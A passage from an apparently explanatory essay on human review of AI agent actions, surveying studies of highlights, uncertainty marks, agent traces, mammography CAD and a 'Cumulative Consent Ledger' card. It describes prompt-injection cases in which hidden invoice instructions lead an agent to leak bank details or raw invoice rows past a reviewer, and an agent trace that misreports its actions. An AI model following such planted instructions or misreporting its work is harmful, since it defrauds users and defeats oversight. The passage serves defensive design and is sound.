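Averaging keeps a long word from scoring as uncertain just because it has many tokens.

A low probability means the model had other plausible ways to continue, and all of them may be correct. A programmer could call a running total "total", "sum", "result" or "tally". If the model gives each name a probability of 25%, whichever one it writes will score 0.75 for uncertainty, although none is a mistake. An error can score close to zero if it is what usually comes next in similar text. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that contains a 1 where it needs a -1. The low-probability highlight falls on the function's name, which is not necessarily wrong, and misses the 1.

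The same would probably happen with the Harlow Print payment. Suppose, using invented figures, that the agent gives each token of the account number a probability of 0.999 because it is copying the number from the invoice, and gives the first word of the memo 0.3 because it could have described the order in many ways. The memo then scores 0.7 and the account number 0.001, so the memo is highlighted even though it is the harmless field.

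Running the model several times and comparing the results doesn't solve the problem. According to *SpanUQ* (2026), uncertainty measured this way is lowest for confident hallucinations, false claims that the model repeats every time. An agent that reads the forged invoice twenty times will probably copy the same account number each time.

A highlight can instead show how likely a person is to change the token. The model that wrote the text can't supply this probability directly, so a separate program has to predict it from records of how people edited similar text. The unusual variable name should score low, because few people would change it, and the 1 should score high if people usually notice it is wrong.

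### Thirty programmers and three tasks

Vasconcelos and colleagues compared both signals in an experiment with 30 programmers at a large technology company. Each programmer had three short tasks and up to ten minutes for each. They started from code that an OpenAI model had written in 2022, and all three pieces of code contained errors:

- The first program was supposed to recognise numbers divisible by no primes other than 2, 3 and 5. Its logic was sound, but it had many syntax errors, including words that don't exist in the programming language.
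- The second converted a number to base 7 and added an unwanted "0" to every result.
- The third found the most common word in a text and needed two small corrections.

Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with low-probability tokens highlighted, and one with highlights on the tokens people were likely to edit. The researchers varied which task came with which highlights and set the thresholds so that the two methods marked almost the same amount of text, 205 and 203 characters across the three programs.

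| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time per task | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Tests the finished code passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers were significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the probability-based ones. They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference was smaller and could be due to chance (p = 0.066). The differences in accuracy were not significant either, although accuracy was highest with the edit-based highlights on all three tasks. The time limit makes both results harder to interpret. Programmers ran out of time on 70% of tasks without highlights or with probability-based ones, and on 44% with edit-based ones, so accuracy partly reflects whether they finished.

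Participants left 35.3% of the edit predictor's chosen tokens unchanged when those tokens were highlighted, compared with 53.5% when they were not. For low-probability tokens, highlighting made almost no difference (73.9% with highlights and 76.8% without). People evidently ignored highlights on code that looked fine. One participant said there were so many probability-based highlights that "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

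The edit predictor had an advantage in these results that it wouldn't have on new code. To build it, the researchers gave the same three programs to other programmers, six for each task, and highlighted the tokens that at least four of the six had changed. The highlights therefore nearly marked the correct edits. A predictor for new code would have to generalise from people's edits to other programs, and the study didn't test one.

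Even this predictor could not mark missing code. In the base 7 task, deleting the highlighted "0" was enough to pass every test the programmers could run, but the program still failed in one special case. Three of the nine programmers with edit-based highlights submitted this incomplete version, as did three of ten with probability-based highlights and two of eleven with none. Those with edit-based highlights submitted it soonest, after 6.84 minutes on average, compared with 9.05 for those with probability-based highlights and 7.53 for those with none. The groups are too small to show that the highlights made anyone careless.

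Several programmers also complained that they didn't know what to do about a highlight. One couldn't tell whether to delete the marked word, add to it or distrust the whole line.

### Better detectors and the people who use them

Like the tools trained on reviewers' comments, a predictor trained on people's edits learns to miss the errors people miss. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) instead pairs incorrect AI-written programs with the smallest repair that fixes each one, and uses these pairs to estimate which lines and tokens need to change. An error can therefore count even if most reviewers would have missed it. The equivalent for payments would be a record of incorrect payments and their correct values. Most companies have few such examples, and a model trained on them would still need to weight each error by its cost, as discussed earlier.

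Current models also seldom make the syntax errors that filled the first program in 2022, so a highlighting tool now has to find subtler errors, such as the missing case in the second program. Meta's Spotlight, described earlier, usually missed the known problem in a code change.

A better detector may not help people much. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) had 42 professional editors correct machine translations in which highlights marked possible errors. Some highlights came from people and others from software, including one method based on the translation model's uncertainty. How well the highlights worked depended heavily on the subject of the text, the language and the editor's speed. Human-made and automatic highlights differed only modestly in their effect, so improving the software until it matches people is unlikely to change the reviewer's work much.

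### Marks that make wrong answers more convincing

Some highlights show where an answer's facts came from rather than where it might be wrong. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted models to tag the key facts in a question and the places where the answer used them. The interface coloured the tagged passages so that people could match each fact to its use. The researchers asked 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct, with at most two minutes per answer. About half the students saw the colours, and the rest saw the same answers without them.

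The colours cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds. With them, students recognised 84.5% of correct answers instead of 78.8%, but caught only 54.8% of wrong ones instead of 72.2%. Judging by how widely individual scores varied, the improvement on correct answers could be due to chance, but the decline on wrong ones probably isn't.

Nguyen and colleagues estimate that the colours would still improve accuracy overall in practice, because models are usually right. The break-even point follows from the two differences, where e is the share of answers that are wrong:

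```text
gain on correct answers    84.48 - 78.82 =  5.66 points
loss on wrong answers      72.21 - 54.83 = 17.38 points

break-even:   5.66 × (1 - e) = 17.38 × e
              e ≈ 0.25
```

When fewer than about a quarter of answers are wrong, the colours raise overall accuracy. But overall accuracy is a poor measure for approvals, because it can rise even when reviewers miss more errors. If one payment in 500 were wrong and reviewers behaved like these students, the colours would raise their overall accuracy by 5.6 points, but would also raise the share of wrong payments they approved from 28% to 45%.

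Uncertainty highlights can have a similar effect. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, shading on individual words, or a diagram of the AI's reasoning with a score for each step. Everyone could open the links in the answer or search the web.

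People who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI more often than people with no uncertainty information (73.0% of the time instead of 67.4%), but were no more accurate (64.8% and 65.7%). The diagram didn't change how often people agreed, but people who saw it checked less. They opened a link for about 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. Accuracy didn't improve in any group.

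The researchers suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. That saves effort, but the scores came from the same model as the answers, and such models often give high confidence to wrong answers. A bookkeeper who sees "account number: 3% uncertain" on a payment card might skip the call to the supplier.

### Reviewing what an agent did

An agent's record is longer to check than a single answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser and displays a trace, a record of its plan, actions and screenshots.

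In the first study, people used the agent as it was. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common reason, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of those six people noticed. In another task, the shopping cart contained two items, but the trace recorded that the agent had added three, and the participant believed the trace.

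The second study compared three summaries of a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed the task's requirements, whether the agent had met each one, and the assumptions it had made. People recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the specification. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so some of this gap may reflect their difficulty. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had worked sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". But a reasonable process can still include a mistake such as a wrong price, which tends to be hard to see in a flowchart.

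In the third study, the researchers compared the original trace with an interface that combined the specification with the full trace and linked each requirement to the passages and screenshots that supported it. With each interface, each person judged four answers, two of which were wrong.

| | Original trace | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
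| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The difference in accuracy amounts to two judgments out of 48. According to the paper's breakdown, people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new design's small advantage came entirely from correct answers, two of which people had rejected when they used the original trace. The new design helped people find errors about 40 seconds faster, but they didn't find more of them, and they felt surer about the ones they missed. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit, and the size of the rise in confidence is also very uncertain.

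The green ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers added them by hand but followed the agent's own trace, so a requirement got a tick even when the trace wrongly recorded it as met. People often checked what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. The list of assumptions is more promising because it can reveal a choice that the reviewer would have made differently, such as which ticket price to use. For Harlow Print, a useful entry would be "Assumed that the bank details on the invoice are current".

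### Evidence compared with verdicts

*Should I Share this Translation?* (2025) compares highlights with aids that let people judge for themselves. Seventy-three English speakers who knew no Spanish decided whether a machine translation into Spanish was safe to give to a neighbour. Some saw highlighted errors or an AI's explanation of the translation's quality. Others saw the Spanish translated back into English, or a table of questions and answers for comparing the translation with the original. Every aid except the highlights significantly improved people's decisions, and the table helped more than either the highlights or the explanation. The highlights and explanations led people to change their decisions more often, including from right to wrong.

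Someone who can't read Spanish can't judge a highlighted Spanish word, but they can notice an odd sentence in English. Highlighting an account number likewise doesn't help a bookkeeper who can't tell by reading it whether it is right.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of fact-checking aids. They built an AI that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and judged whether a sentence was accurate. They then showed different groups of people different parts of the AI's work and measured how well each group judged the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident.

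People who saw only the search results and quotations, not the AI's verdict, were right 79.3% of the time when that verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%. The evidence clearly helped in the first case, but the difference in the second is too small to count as a benefit. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people did significantly worse than those without help.

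In a later round, the people in the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer measurably helped them, and the version with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate overall. A bookkeeper who has reviewed hundreds of payments may be closer to this group, which is a reason to retest an aid once its users are experienced.

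A follow-up with the same lead researcher, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), tried other kinds of help on harder and more varied questions. One was to show people the AI's two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each. On questions where the AI had low confidence, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. Accuracy improved by 17.4 points when the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points, which could be chance, when it was wrong. People tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

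Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and giving people the parts the AI was unsure about. This helped with some factual questions but didn't improve detection of deception. For a conversation in which an AI might be acting deceptively while offering gardening advice, the software produced questions about gardening and none about deception. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so highlights based on it would have been uninformative too.

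Evidence helps only if people read it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put two source documents one click away, on the same screen as an AI's verdict on a claim. Of their 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, whereas only 10 to 28% of people followed the links in earlier studies that linked to outside pages. People who also saw a written explanation were less likely to open everything (55 to 57%, compared with 83% of those without one). Participants still accepted the AI's verdict 36% of the time when it was wrong, and the kind of explanation made no significant difference to this rate. Everyone had access to the evidence, so the study can't show how much it helped.

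### Marks that change when the payment is wrong

The aids that improved people's decisions mostly gave them something they could understand and compare with the output, such as a quotation or an English sentence. The aids that only saved time or added confidence tended to repackage the AI's own work, so they repeated its errors. The studies differ too much to prove that this is the reason, but it fits how evidence works in general, since a mark is informative only if it is more likely to appear on a wrong value than on a right one. The warning that an account is new meets this condition, as the earlier calculation with invented rates showed. A low-probability highlight is uninformative if it is equally likely to appear on a forged account number and a genuine one.

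A designer can test an aid on paper before building it, by working out what the reviewer would see in different cases. For Harlow Print, suppose that the supplier has not changed banks:

| Aid | Correct account | Forged invoice | Agent misreads a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight on low-probability digits | No highlight | No highlight | Perhaps a highlight on that digit |
| Matching colours on the card and the invoice | Numbers match | Numbers match | One digit differs |
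| Tick for "Account taken from invoice" | Tick | Tick | Tick |
| Last month's account beside the new one | Same | Different | One digit differs |

Only last month's account number reveals the forgery. The tick looks the same in all three cases and would mainly reassure the bookkeeper. The probability highlight could still be useful for a badly scanned invoice, where the agent gives similar probabilities to a 3 and an 8. The card could then show that part of the scan beside the digit for the bookkeeper to read.

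## What happens to errors outside the highlights?

Showing last month's account number beside the new one helps only when the account is wrong. If the card highlights four of the fourteen fields in the Harlow Print payment and the error is in one of the other ten, the highlights may make the bookkeeper less likely to find it. How often this happens depends partly on highlighting validity, the probability that an error, if there is one, is in a highlighted part.

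### The highlighting paradox

Highlighting doesn't even reliably speed up a search. Fisher and Tan noted in the 1980s that people could take longer to find an item on a small display with highlighting than without it, which they called the highlighting paradox in a 1989 paper. The benefit depends on the type of highlight, its validity, and how likely people are to look at the highlighted items first, according to Johnson, Liao and Tse's summary in *The Effect of Symbology Location and Format on Attentional Deployment* (2003).

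A simple model shows how validity matters. Say that a card has n fields and highlights h of them. One field contains an error, and the reviewer spends t seconds on each field until the error turns up. Without highlights, the error is equally likely to be the first field the reviewer checks, the last, or any in between. With highlights, the reviewer checks the highlighted fields first, and the error is among them with probability v:

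```text
error in a highlighted field (probability v)     t × (h + 1) / 2
error in another field (probability 1 - v)       t × ( h + (n - h + 1) / 2 )

mean time with highlights                        t × ( h + 1 + (1 - v) × n ) / 2
mean time without highlights                     t × ( n + 1 ) / 2
```

The first mean is lower when v is greater than h/n. For four highlighted fields out of fourteen, the threshold is only 0.29, which is also the validity of four highlights placed at random. At a validity of 0.9, the reviewer checks an average of 3.2 fields before finding the error, compared with 7.5 without highlights. At a validity of 0, the reviewer checks an average of 9.5. *Minimizing the Time to Search Visual Displays* (Fisher, Coury and colleagues, 1989) also uses a mathematical model of search, to work out which options in a long list a designer should highlight.

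The formula assumes that people start with the highlighted fields. If a reviewer checks them last, the mean time becomes t × (n - h + 1 + v × n) / 2, or 11.8 fields at a validity of 0.9. A reviewer who checks them first on half the cards and last on the other half averages 7.5 fields, the same as with no highlights, whatever their validity. So accurate highlighting can slow down reviewers who usually check the highlighted fields last.

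People seem to avoid the highlighted item surprisingly often. In *Fast Learning in a Simple Probabilistic Visual Environment*, Tamborello and Byrne describe a version of Fisher and Tan's task in which students looked for the one digit below five in a row of five digits. On some trials one digit was red. In an earlier experiment, even students for whom the red digit was always the right one took an average of 602 milliseconds when it appeared. That is about halfway between the 300 or so it should have taken to go straight to the red digit and the 900 or so to search the whole row. Tamborello and Byrne wondered whether people were avoiding the red digit as often as they used it.

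Layout also affects how much highlighting can help. *Display Format and Highlighting Validity Effects on Search Performance* (Rudisill, O'Brien and colleagues, 1991) tested highlights on realistic Space Shuttle screens. On the existing, badly arranged screens, correct highlights sped up the search and incorrect ones did no harm. On screens that the researchers had rearranged according to design principles, highlights had no reliable effect either way. Reviewers may gain little speed from highlighting on an approval card that already groups its fields well.

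A larger problem with applying these results to approvals is that every card in the model contains an error, while most real payments don't. A reviewer who keeps reading until they find an error will read all fourteen fields of a correct payment, with or without highlights. Highlighting can save time on correct payments only if the reviewer stops early, and a reviewer who stops early will miss any errors in the unread fields.

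### When the reviewer stops early

A second model covers these misses. Suppose the reviewer always examines the highlighted fields, then stops with probability s and otherwise reads the rest. Let q be the probability that the same reviewer would have examined the faulty field on a card without highlights:

```text
P(faulty field examined, with highlights)  =  v + (1 - v) × (1 - s)

=  1 - s × (1 - v)

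highlighting helps when   1 - s × (1 - v) > q
that is, when             v > 1 - (1 - q) / s
```

If the reviewer stops 80% of the time and would have examined the faulty field half the time unaided, validity has to exceed 0.375. These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody has measured s or q for approval cards:

| Validity | Faulty field examined with highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
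| 0.9 | 92% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 76% | 50% |
| 0.375 | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 20% | 50% |

Highlights with a validity of 0.33 would exceed the 0.29 threshold for speed but would increase misses. A designer who measured only search speed could therefore choose a display that makes people miss more errors.

Getting people to continue reading can matter as much as improving the highlights. If the reviewer stopped only 40% of the time, the faulty field would get examined at least 60% of the time even at a validity of 0, and highlighting could never do worse than no highlighting in this example. (Examining a field still doesn't guarantee that the reviewer recognises the error.)

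Validity should count only errors that matter, or weight each error by the loss it causes. Counting all errors equally would make good highlights look terrible. With the invented figures used earlier to rank four of the fields, highlighting the account and the amount would cover only about 10% of the errors but 99.5% of the expected loss.

Both models treat validity as a fixed property of the display. This is reasonable for accidents, because which digit an agent misreads doesn't depend on what the card highlights. But an attacker can choose what to alter based on the highlights.

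Suppose a thief has access to Harlow Print's mailbox and sends the company an invoice with hidden instructions for the agent. The thief leaves the account and amount unchanged but gets the agent to copy other suppliers' bank details into the memo. The payment service then emails the memo to Harlow Print's usual billing address, where the thief reads it. Every highlighted field is correct, so the validity for this attack is 0. With the numbers above, the highlights would cut the bookkeeper's chance of examining the memo from 50% to 20%.

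A company that estimated validity from past mistakes wouldn't notice this weakness. If the highlights covered 90% of accidental errors and no attacks, overall validity would stay above 0.375 until attacks made up about 58% of all errors. The average would therefore look acceptable even if a few attacks caused most of the losses.

### Software marks in breast screening

Breast screening is a good test of whether people behave like the reviewer in the second model. Radiologists read large numbers of mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), and fewer than 1% show cancer. Since the late 1990s, many have used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspect areas. As with an approval card, the target is rare, the marks are imperfect, and a miss can be serious.

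In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), students with no medical training learned to recognise a few cancers and then searched 1,000 mammograms in each condition. One in ten contained a cancer that Kunar had edited into a healthy image. A red box surrounded 60 of the 100 cancers. Another 20 images with cancer had a box in the wrong place, and the last 20 had no box. A quarter of the healthy images also had a box.

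Students missed the fewest cancers when the box was in the right place and the most when there was no box. That alone doesn't show that the marks made anyone worse at finding unmarked cancers. But Kunar also describes earlier experiments, by the same group and by others, in which people using the software missed more of the cancers it failed to mark than people who never saw any marks did. The model predicts this when s is large.

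Kunar also varied when the boxes appeared, with about 20 students in each of two experiments:

| Experiment | When the boxes appeared | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | With the image | 26% |
| 1 | Only if the student asked | 32% |
| 2 | With the image | 29% |
| 2 | After the student's first answer | 21% |

Students who could choose whether to see the boxes asked for them on only 34% of images, and were not reliably more likely to ask when an image showed a cancer. They therefore lost much of the benefit of correct boxes, but they raised fewer false alarms (17%, compared with 30% when the boxes were always shown).

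Showing the boxes after a first answer worked best overall, without raising more false alarms. The gain came from images where the box was in the wrong place. Students spent about 1.3 seconds on their first answer and only half a second on their second, too little for a proper second search. Kunar thinks they probably saw a box, assumed the software had found something they had missed, and changed their answer to "cancer". The experiment recorded only whether they thought a cancer was present, so some of these correct answers may have been based on the wrong spot. A reviewer who rejected a payment because of the wrong field would still stop it, but the real error might remain in the corrected request.

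### Does it help to warn people?

A system could warn reviewers that its highlights are incomplete. Kunar and Watson (2023) tested this kind of warning in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, using three experiments with 40 people each. In the first, half the participants read that the boxes marking possible cancers greatly help people find them, and half read that the boxes could make them miss a cancer. Which message they read had no measurable effect on misses or false alarms.

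The second experiment used a much blunter message, which told people that the boxes were often wrong and ended, "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". The comparison group was told to use them. When half the images contained cancers, people who got the warning missed fewer cancers outside a misplaced box, and did no worse when the box was right. When only one image in ten contained a cancer, the warning did not reduce misses, although it still reduced false alarms. Harmful payments are rarer still, so a line such as "Check the other fields too" probably won't help much.

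Telling people how accurate the software was didn't help either. Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, tested 645 people online with software that marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers correctly. Only some groups learned the figure in advance. People missed fewer cancers when the marks were more accurate, but knowing the figure didn't change how many they missed. People who knew it raised more false alarms with the two less accurate systems and were worse overall at telling cancers from healthy tissue. Printing "These highlights catch 83% of errors" on an approval card might therefore not get reviewers to read beyond the highlights.

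In the same experiment, none of the six groups with marks missed significantly more or fewer cancers than the group without software, even when the marks were right only a third of the time. The gains on marked cancers may roughly offset the losses on unmarked ones over a fairly wide range of validity. Each person saw only 12 cancers, though, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

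Less conspicuous highlighting doesn't solve the problem either. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the box with a few words beside the image, so nothing on the image drew the eye. Across four experiments with 152 people, participants still tended to miss more cancers when the software hadn't raised an alarm. They apparently took the lack of an alarm as evidence that there was no cancer.

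Patterson and Kunar also compared software that displayed a message only when it detected a possible cancer with software that displayed one on every image, such as "Cancer Absent". People missed more cancers when every image had a message. The best version displayed "Cancer Present" when it detected a possible cancer and otherwise displayed nothing. A payment card should therefore not display a green "No problems found", even if the software found none.

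### Radiologists and newer AI

Students who have just learned to recognise four cancers may depend on software more than radiologists do. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) had eight qualified readers examine real mammograms, first without the software's marks and then with them. The readers recalled for further tests 82% of the women whose cancer the software had marked, but only 15% (29 of 193) of those whose cancer it had not.

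Much of the gap probably arose because the unmarked cancers were harder to see, not because readers neglected unmarked areas. The study included cancers that doctors diagnosed years after the film was taken, and many of these would have been faint or invisible at the time. The software marked 94% of the cancers found at the original screening but only 17% of the later ones. Both the software and the readers would tend to miss the hardest cases, even if the marks didn't influence the readers. The readers were also good at dismissing false marks, and recalled only 7% of the healthy women whose films had one.

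In everyday use, the older software seems to have achieved little. Patterson and Kunar describe a large American study by Lehman and colleagues that compared digital mammograms read with and without CAD and found no improvement in screening performance. Kunar cites an estimate that the technology was by then costing over $400 million a year. Developers had typically tested it on sets of images with far more cancers than radiologists normally see, and someone testing an approval card could easily make the same mistake.

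Newer AI systems are better, and their clinical results are much more encouraging. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. The trial included 105,934 women, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). Half had AI-supported screening, and half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read every image. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include those the screening missed, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 without. AI-supported screening also detected a larger share of cancers than standard screening, which detected 73.8% according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so healthy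 women were no more likely to get a false alarm with AI.

The trial shows that people and software can work well together, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the marks, because the AI also sorted the images by risk. One radiologist read most of them, and two read the riskiest. A similar system for approvals would decide which payments need a second reviewer as well as which fields to highlight.

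Readers still depend on marks, even with better software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a July 2026 study in which the AI sometimes failed to flag a cancer. In those cases, the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39%, and they fixated on the images less often and for less time. The readers were radiologists, so training evidently doesn't prevent the effect.

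These two figures can replace the invented ones in the model if detecting a cancer counts as examining the faulty field. With q at 0.71 and 1 - s at 0.39, highlights help when their validity exceeds about 0.52. The true threshold would be somewhat higher, because radiologists also miss some cancers that the software marks. A good modern system should easily exceed it, which fits the MASAI result. The calculation also suggests that a system can improve overall detection while making people much less likely to catch what it misses.

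Attention doesn't always shift so harmfully. Gommers also led an earlier eye-tracking study of radiologists. According to *Sharper Screening*, a summary of its results, radiologists with AI support spent more time on suspicious regions and less on the rest of the breast, but looked at about as much of the image overall. The designer of an approval card would want roughly the same behavior, with reviewers looking quickly at every field and longer at the account number.

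### Keeping the other fields in view

The simplest remedy is to keep the unhighlighted fields visible. When Kunar's students had to ask for extra information, they did so only 34% of the time. If reviewers opened "Show more fields" equally rarely, they could catch an error in a hidden field on at most 34% of the cards that had one. The simulations described earlier also support keeping every field visible, since attacks got past a card showing only the payee and amount more often than a full card.

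Showing every field draws reviewers' attention away from the account number. A reasonable compromise is the wallet standard's rule described earlier, which hides a field only while it has its expected value. The memo can hold any text, so it should stay visible below the highlighted fields in ordinary type.

Such rules also make it harder for an attacker to exploit the layout. The memo "Autumn catalogue" is 16 characters long. If the agent instead proposed a memo of 400 characters, or one that contained another supplier's account number, the application could move it to the top and highlight it. A thief who copied bank details into the memo would then draw the reviewer's attention to it.

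### Stating what the software didn't check

A card could also list the checks that the software didn't make. I know of no experiment on such lists, and the mammography results give reasons both for and against them.

 A general caution on every card would probably fail, as Kunar and Watson's mild warning did. An overall "all clear" could do harm. A specific gap beside a specific value is more promising, because it gives the reviewer something to do:

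```text
Payee account    8830172958          CHANGED since last payment
Amount           18,400.00 USD       not compared with the invoice
Notify           billing@harlowprint.example
Memo             "Autumn catalogue"
```

The note beside the amount should appear only when the comparison failed, for instance because the software couldn't read the PDF. A blank space would be worse, since people in Patterson and Kunar's experiments were more likely to miss a cancer when the software flagged nothing.

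### Highlighting ordinary fields at random

A system could also highlight one ordinary field at random on each card, so that every field gets some attention and an attacker can't be sure which ones the reviewer will skip. In the earlier example, one random highlight among the ten ordinary fields would raise the chance that the reviewer examines the thief's memo from 20% to 28%. For highlights with a validity of 0.9, the chance of examining the faulty field would rise only from 92% to 92.8%.

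If the extra highlights led reviewers to skip just one highlighted field in a hundred, that 0.8-point gain would disappear. People notice when highlights become less useful. Tamborello and Byrne changed the validity partway through an experiment with 109 students, without telling them, and the students quickly changed how much they relied on the red digit. In Johnson and colleagues' experiment, eight students searched for a target among nine aircraft symbols, and a symbol's brightness had nothing to do with whether it was the target. The students found bright targets no faster than dim ones, so they had apparently learned to disregard brightness or had never used it.

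Random checks should therefore look different from the highlights. For example, on one card in twenty, the application could ask the reviewer to pick the memo's subject from a short list before approving. An organisation that plants test errors can also put some in ordinary fields, since people in the earlier letter-search experiments improved only at finding the kind of target the tests contained.

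### A first look without highlights

Kunar's best design could be applied fairly directly to an approval card. The reviewer would see the fields in plain type, give a provisional answer, and then see the highlights and confirm or change that answer. American rules already require radiologists who use computer-aided detection (CAD) to read the mammogram without it first.

One objection is that people will rush the first look because they know help is coming. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues that found some evidence of this. People covered less of the image on the first look than when they had no software. In Kunar's experiment, students still missed fewer cancers overall with this design.

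When the box was right, students who first looked at the image without it missed 11% of the cancers, compared with 6% when the box appeared with the image, perhaps because they were reluctant to abandon their first answer. If the highlights were almost always right, a first look without them would do more harm than good. The first look would also add a second decision to every request. It seems best to show well-founded alerts, such as a changed account, immediately, and to delay only the highlights that rest on a model's guess.

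Where a large payment already needs two approvers, the company can show one of them the highlights and the other a plain card. This adds a review without highlights, and nobody has to decide twice. With the same invented numbers, and assuming the two people's lapses are independent, at least one of them would examine the faulty field 96% of the time at a validity of 0.9, compared with 93.6% if both saw the highlights. For the thief's memo, where validity is 0, the figures would be 60% with one plain card and 36% if both saw the highlights.

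## When is it not enough to show the right fields?

Careful reviewers can check every field on a card and still approve a harmful action, because sometimes no field is wrong. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile some suppliers' invoices and report to an outside auditor, who is allowed to see only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note get the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the agent may use the email tool, and the file name is unremarkable. Highlighting the recipient and the attachment would only help the reviewer confirm that both look right.

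This is a cumulative violation, a breach of the user's instructions that can be detected only by comparing the request with earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a recipient the user has ruled out, is evident from the call itself. If a user had set a $1,000 limit on total payments to one supplier, the twenty payments of $920 described earlier would also be a cumulative violation, since each is within the limit but together they exceed it.

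### Showing the consequence

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval card, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, to make such connections visible. It quotes the user's restriction, lists the exact action, and shows the file's history. One sentence then states their combined effect. For the auditor, a simplified version might look like this:

```text
SEND A FILE

You said    "Send the auditor summary totals only"
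Action      Email report.csv to the approved auditor

History     Step 3   Selected raw invoice rows
            Step 4   Wrote those rows to report.csv

Effect      The auditor would receive a file built
            from raw invoice rows.

> Open steps 3 and 4

[ Approve ]   [ Reject ]
```

With the effect line, the reviewer no longer has to work out what report.csv contains, but still has to judge whether the action violates the restriction at the top.

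The researchers tested the ledger on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. Four groups of 20 each saw a different card. The simplest gave a short description, and another gave the exact arguments. A third added the user's restriction and a log of all the steps in time order. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the log card but arranged them around the consequence.

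| Card | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging that information lowered the unsafe approval rate by another 8.3 points, or 7.9 after adjusting for differences such as task type and length. The 95% interval for the adjusted figure runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the rearrangement may not have reduced unsafe approvals at all. The evidence that the rearrangement saved time is slightly stronger. Both fuller cards took at least twice as long as the short description, and people found them considerably more demanding.

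People approved fewer violations with the ledger than with the log. The improvement was similar for cumulative violations (22 of 80 approved with the ledger, 29 of 80 with the log) and local ones (7 of 40 and 10 of 40), although one would expect the ledger to help mainly with cumulative violations. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, each group approved 7 of 30. Hossain and colleagues think one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

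Harmful requests are much rarer in ordinary use than in this study, so the low-prevalence effect would probably make reviewers miss more of them. Even if the ledger group's rates held for 1,000 requests, one of them harmful, reviewers would have about a 76% chance of stopping the harmful one and would refuse about 142 legitimate ones. At 33 seconds each, the decisions would take more than nine hours. A company would do better to use this card only for requests that software has already flagged as suspicious.

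### How the monitor traces a file

The ledger's history comes from a monitor that records the calls the agent makes and their effects. The monitor never reads the agent's own account of its work, for the same reason that a trusted card doesn't. When the agent writes a new file, the monitor gives it the combined ancestry of everything the agent used to make it:

```text
ancestry(new file)  ⊇  ancestry(input 1) ∪ ... ∪ ancestry(input k)
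```

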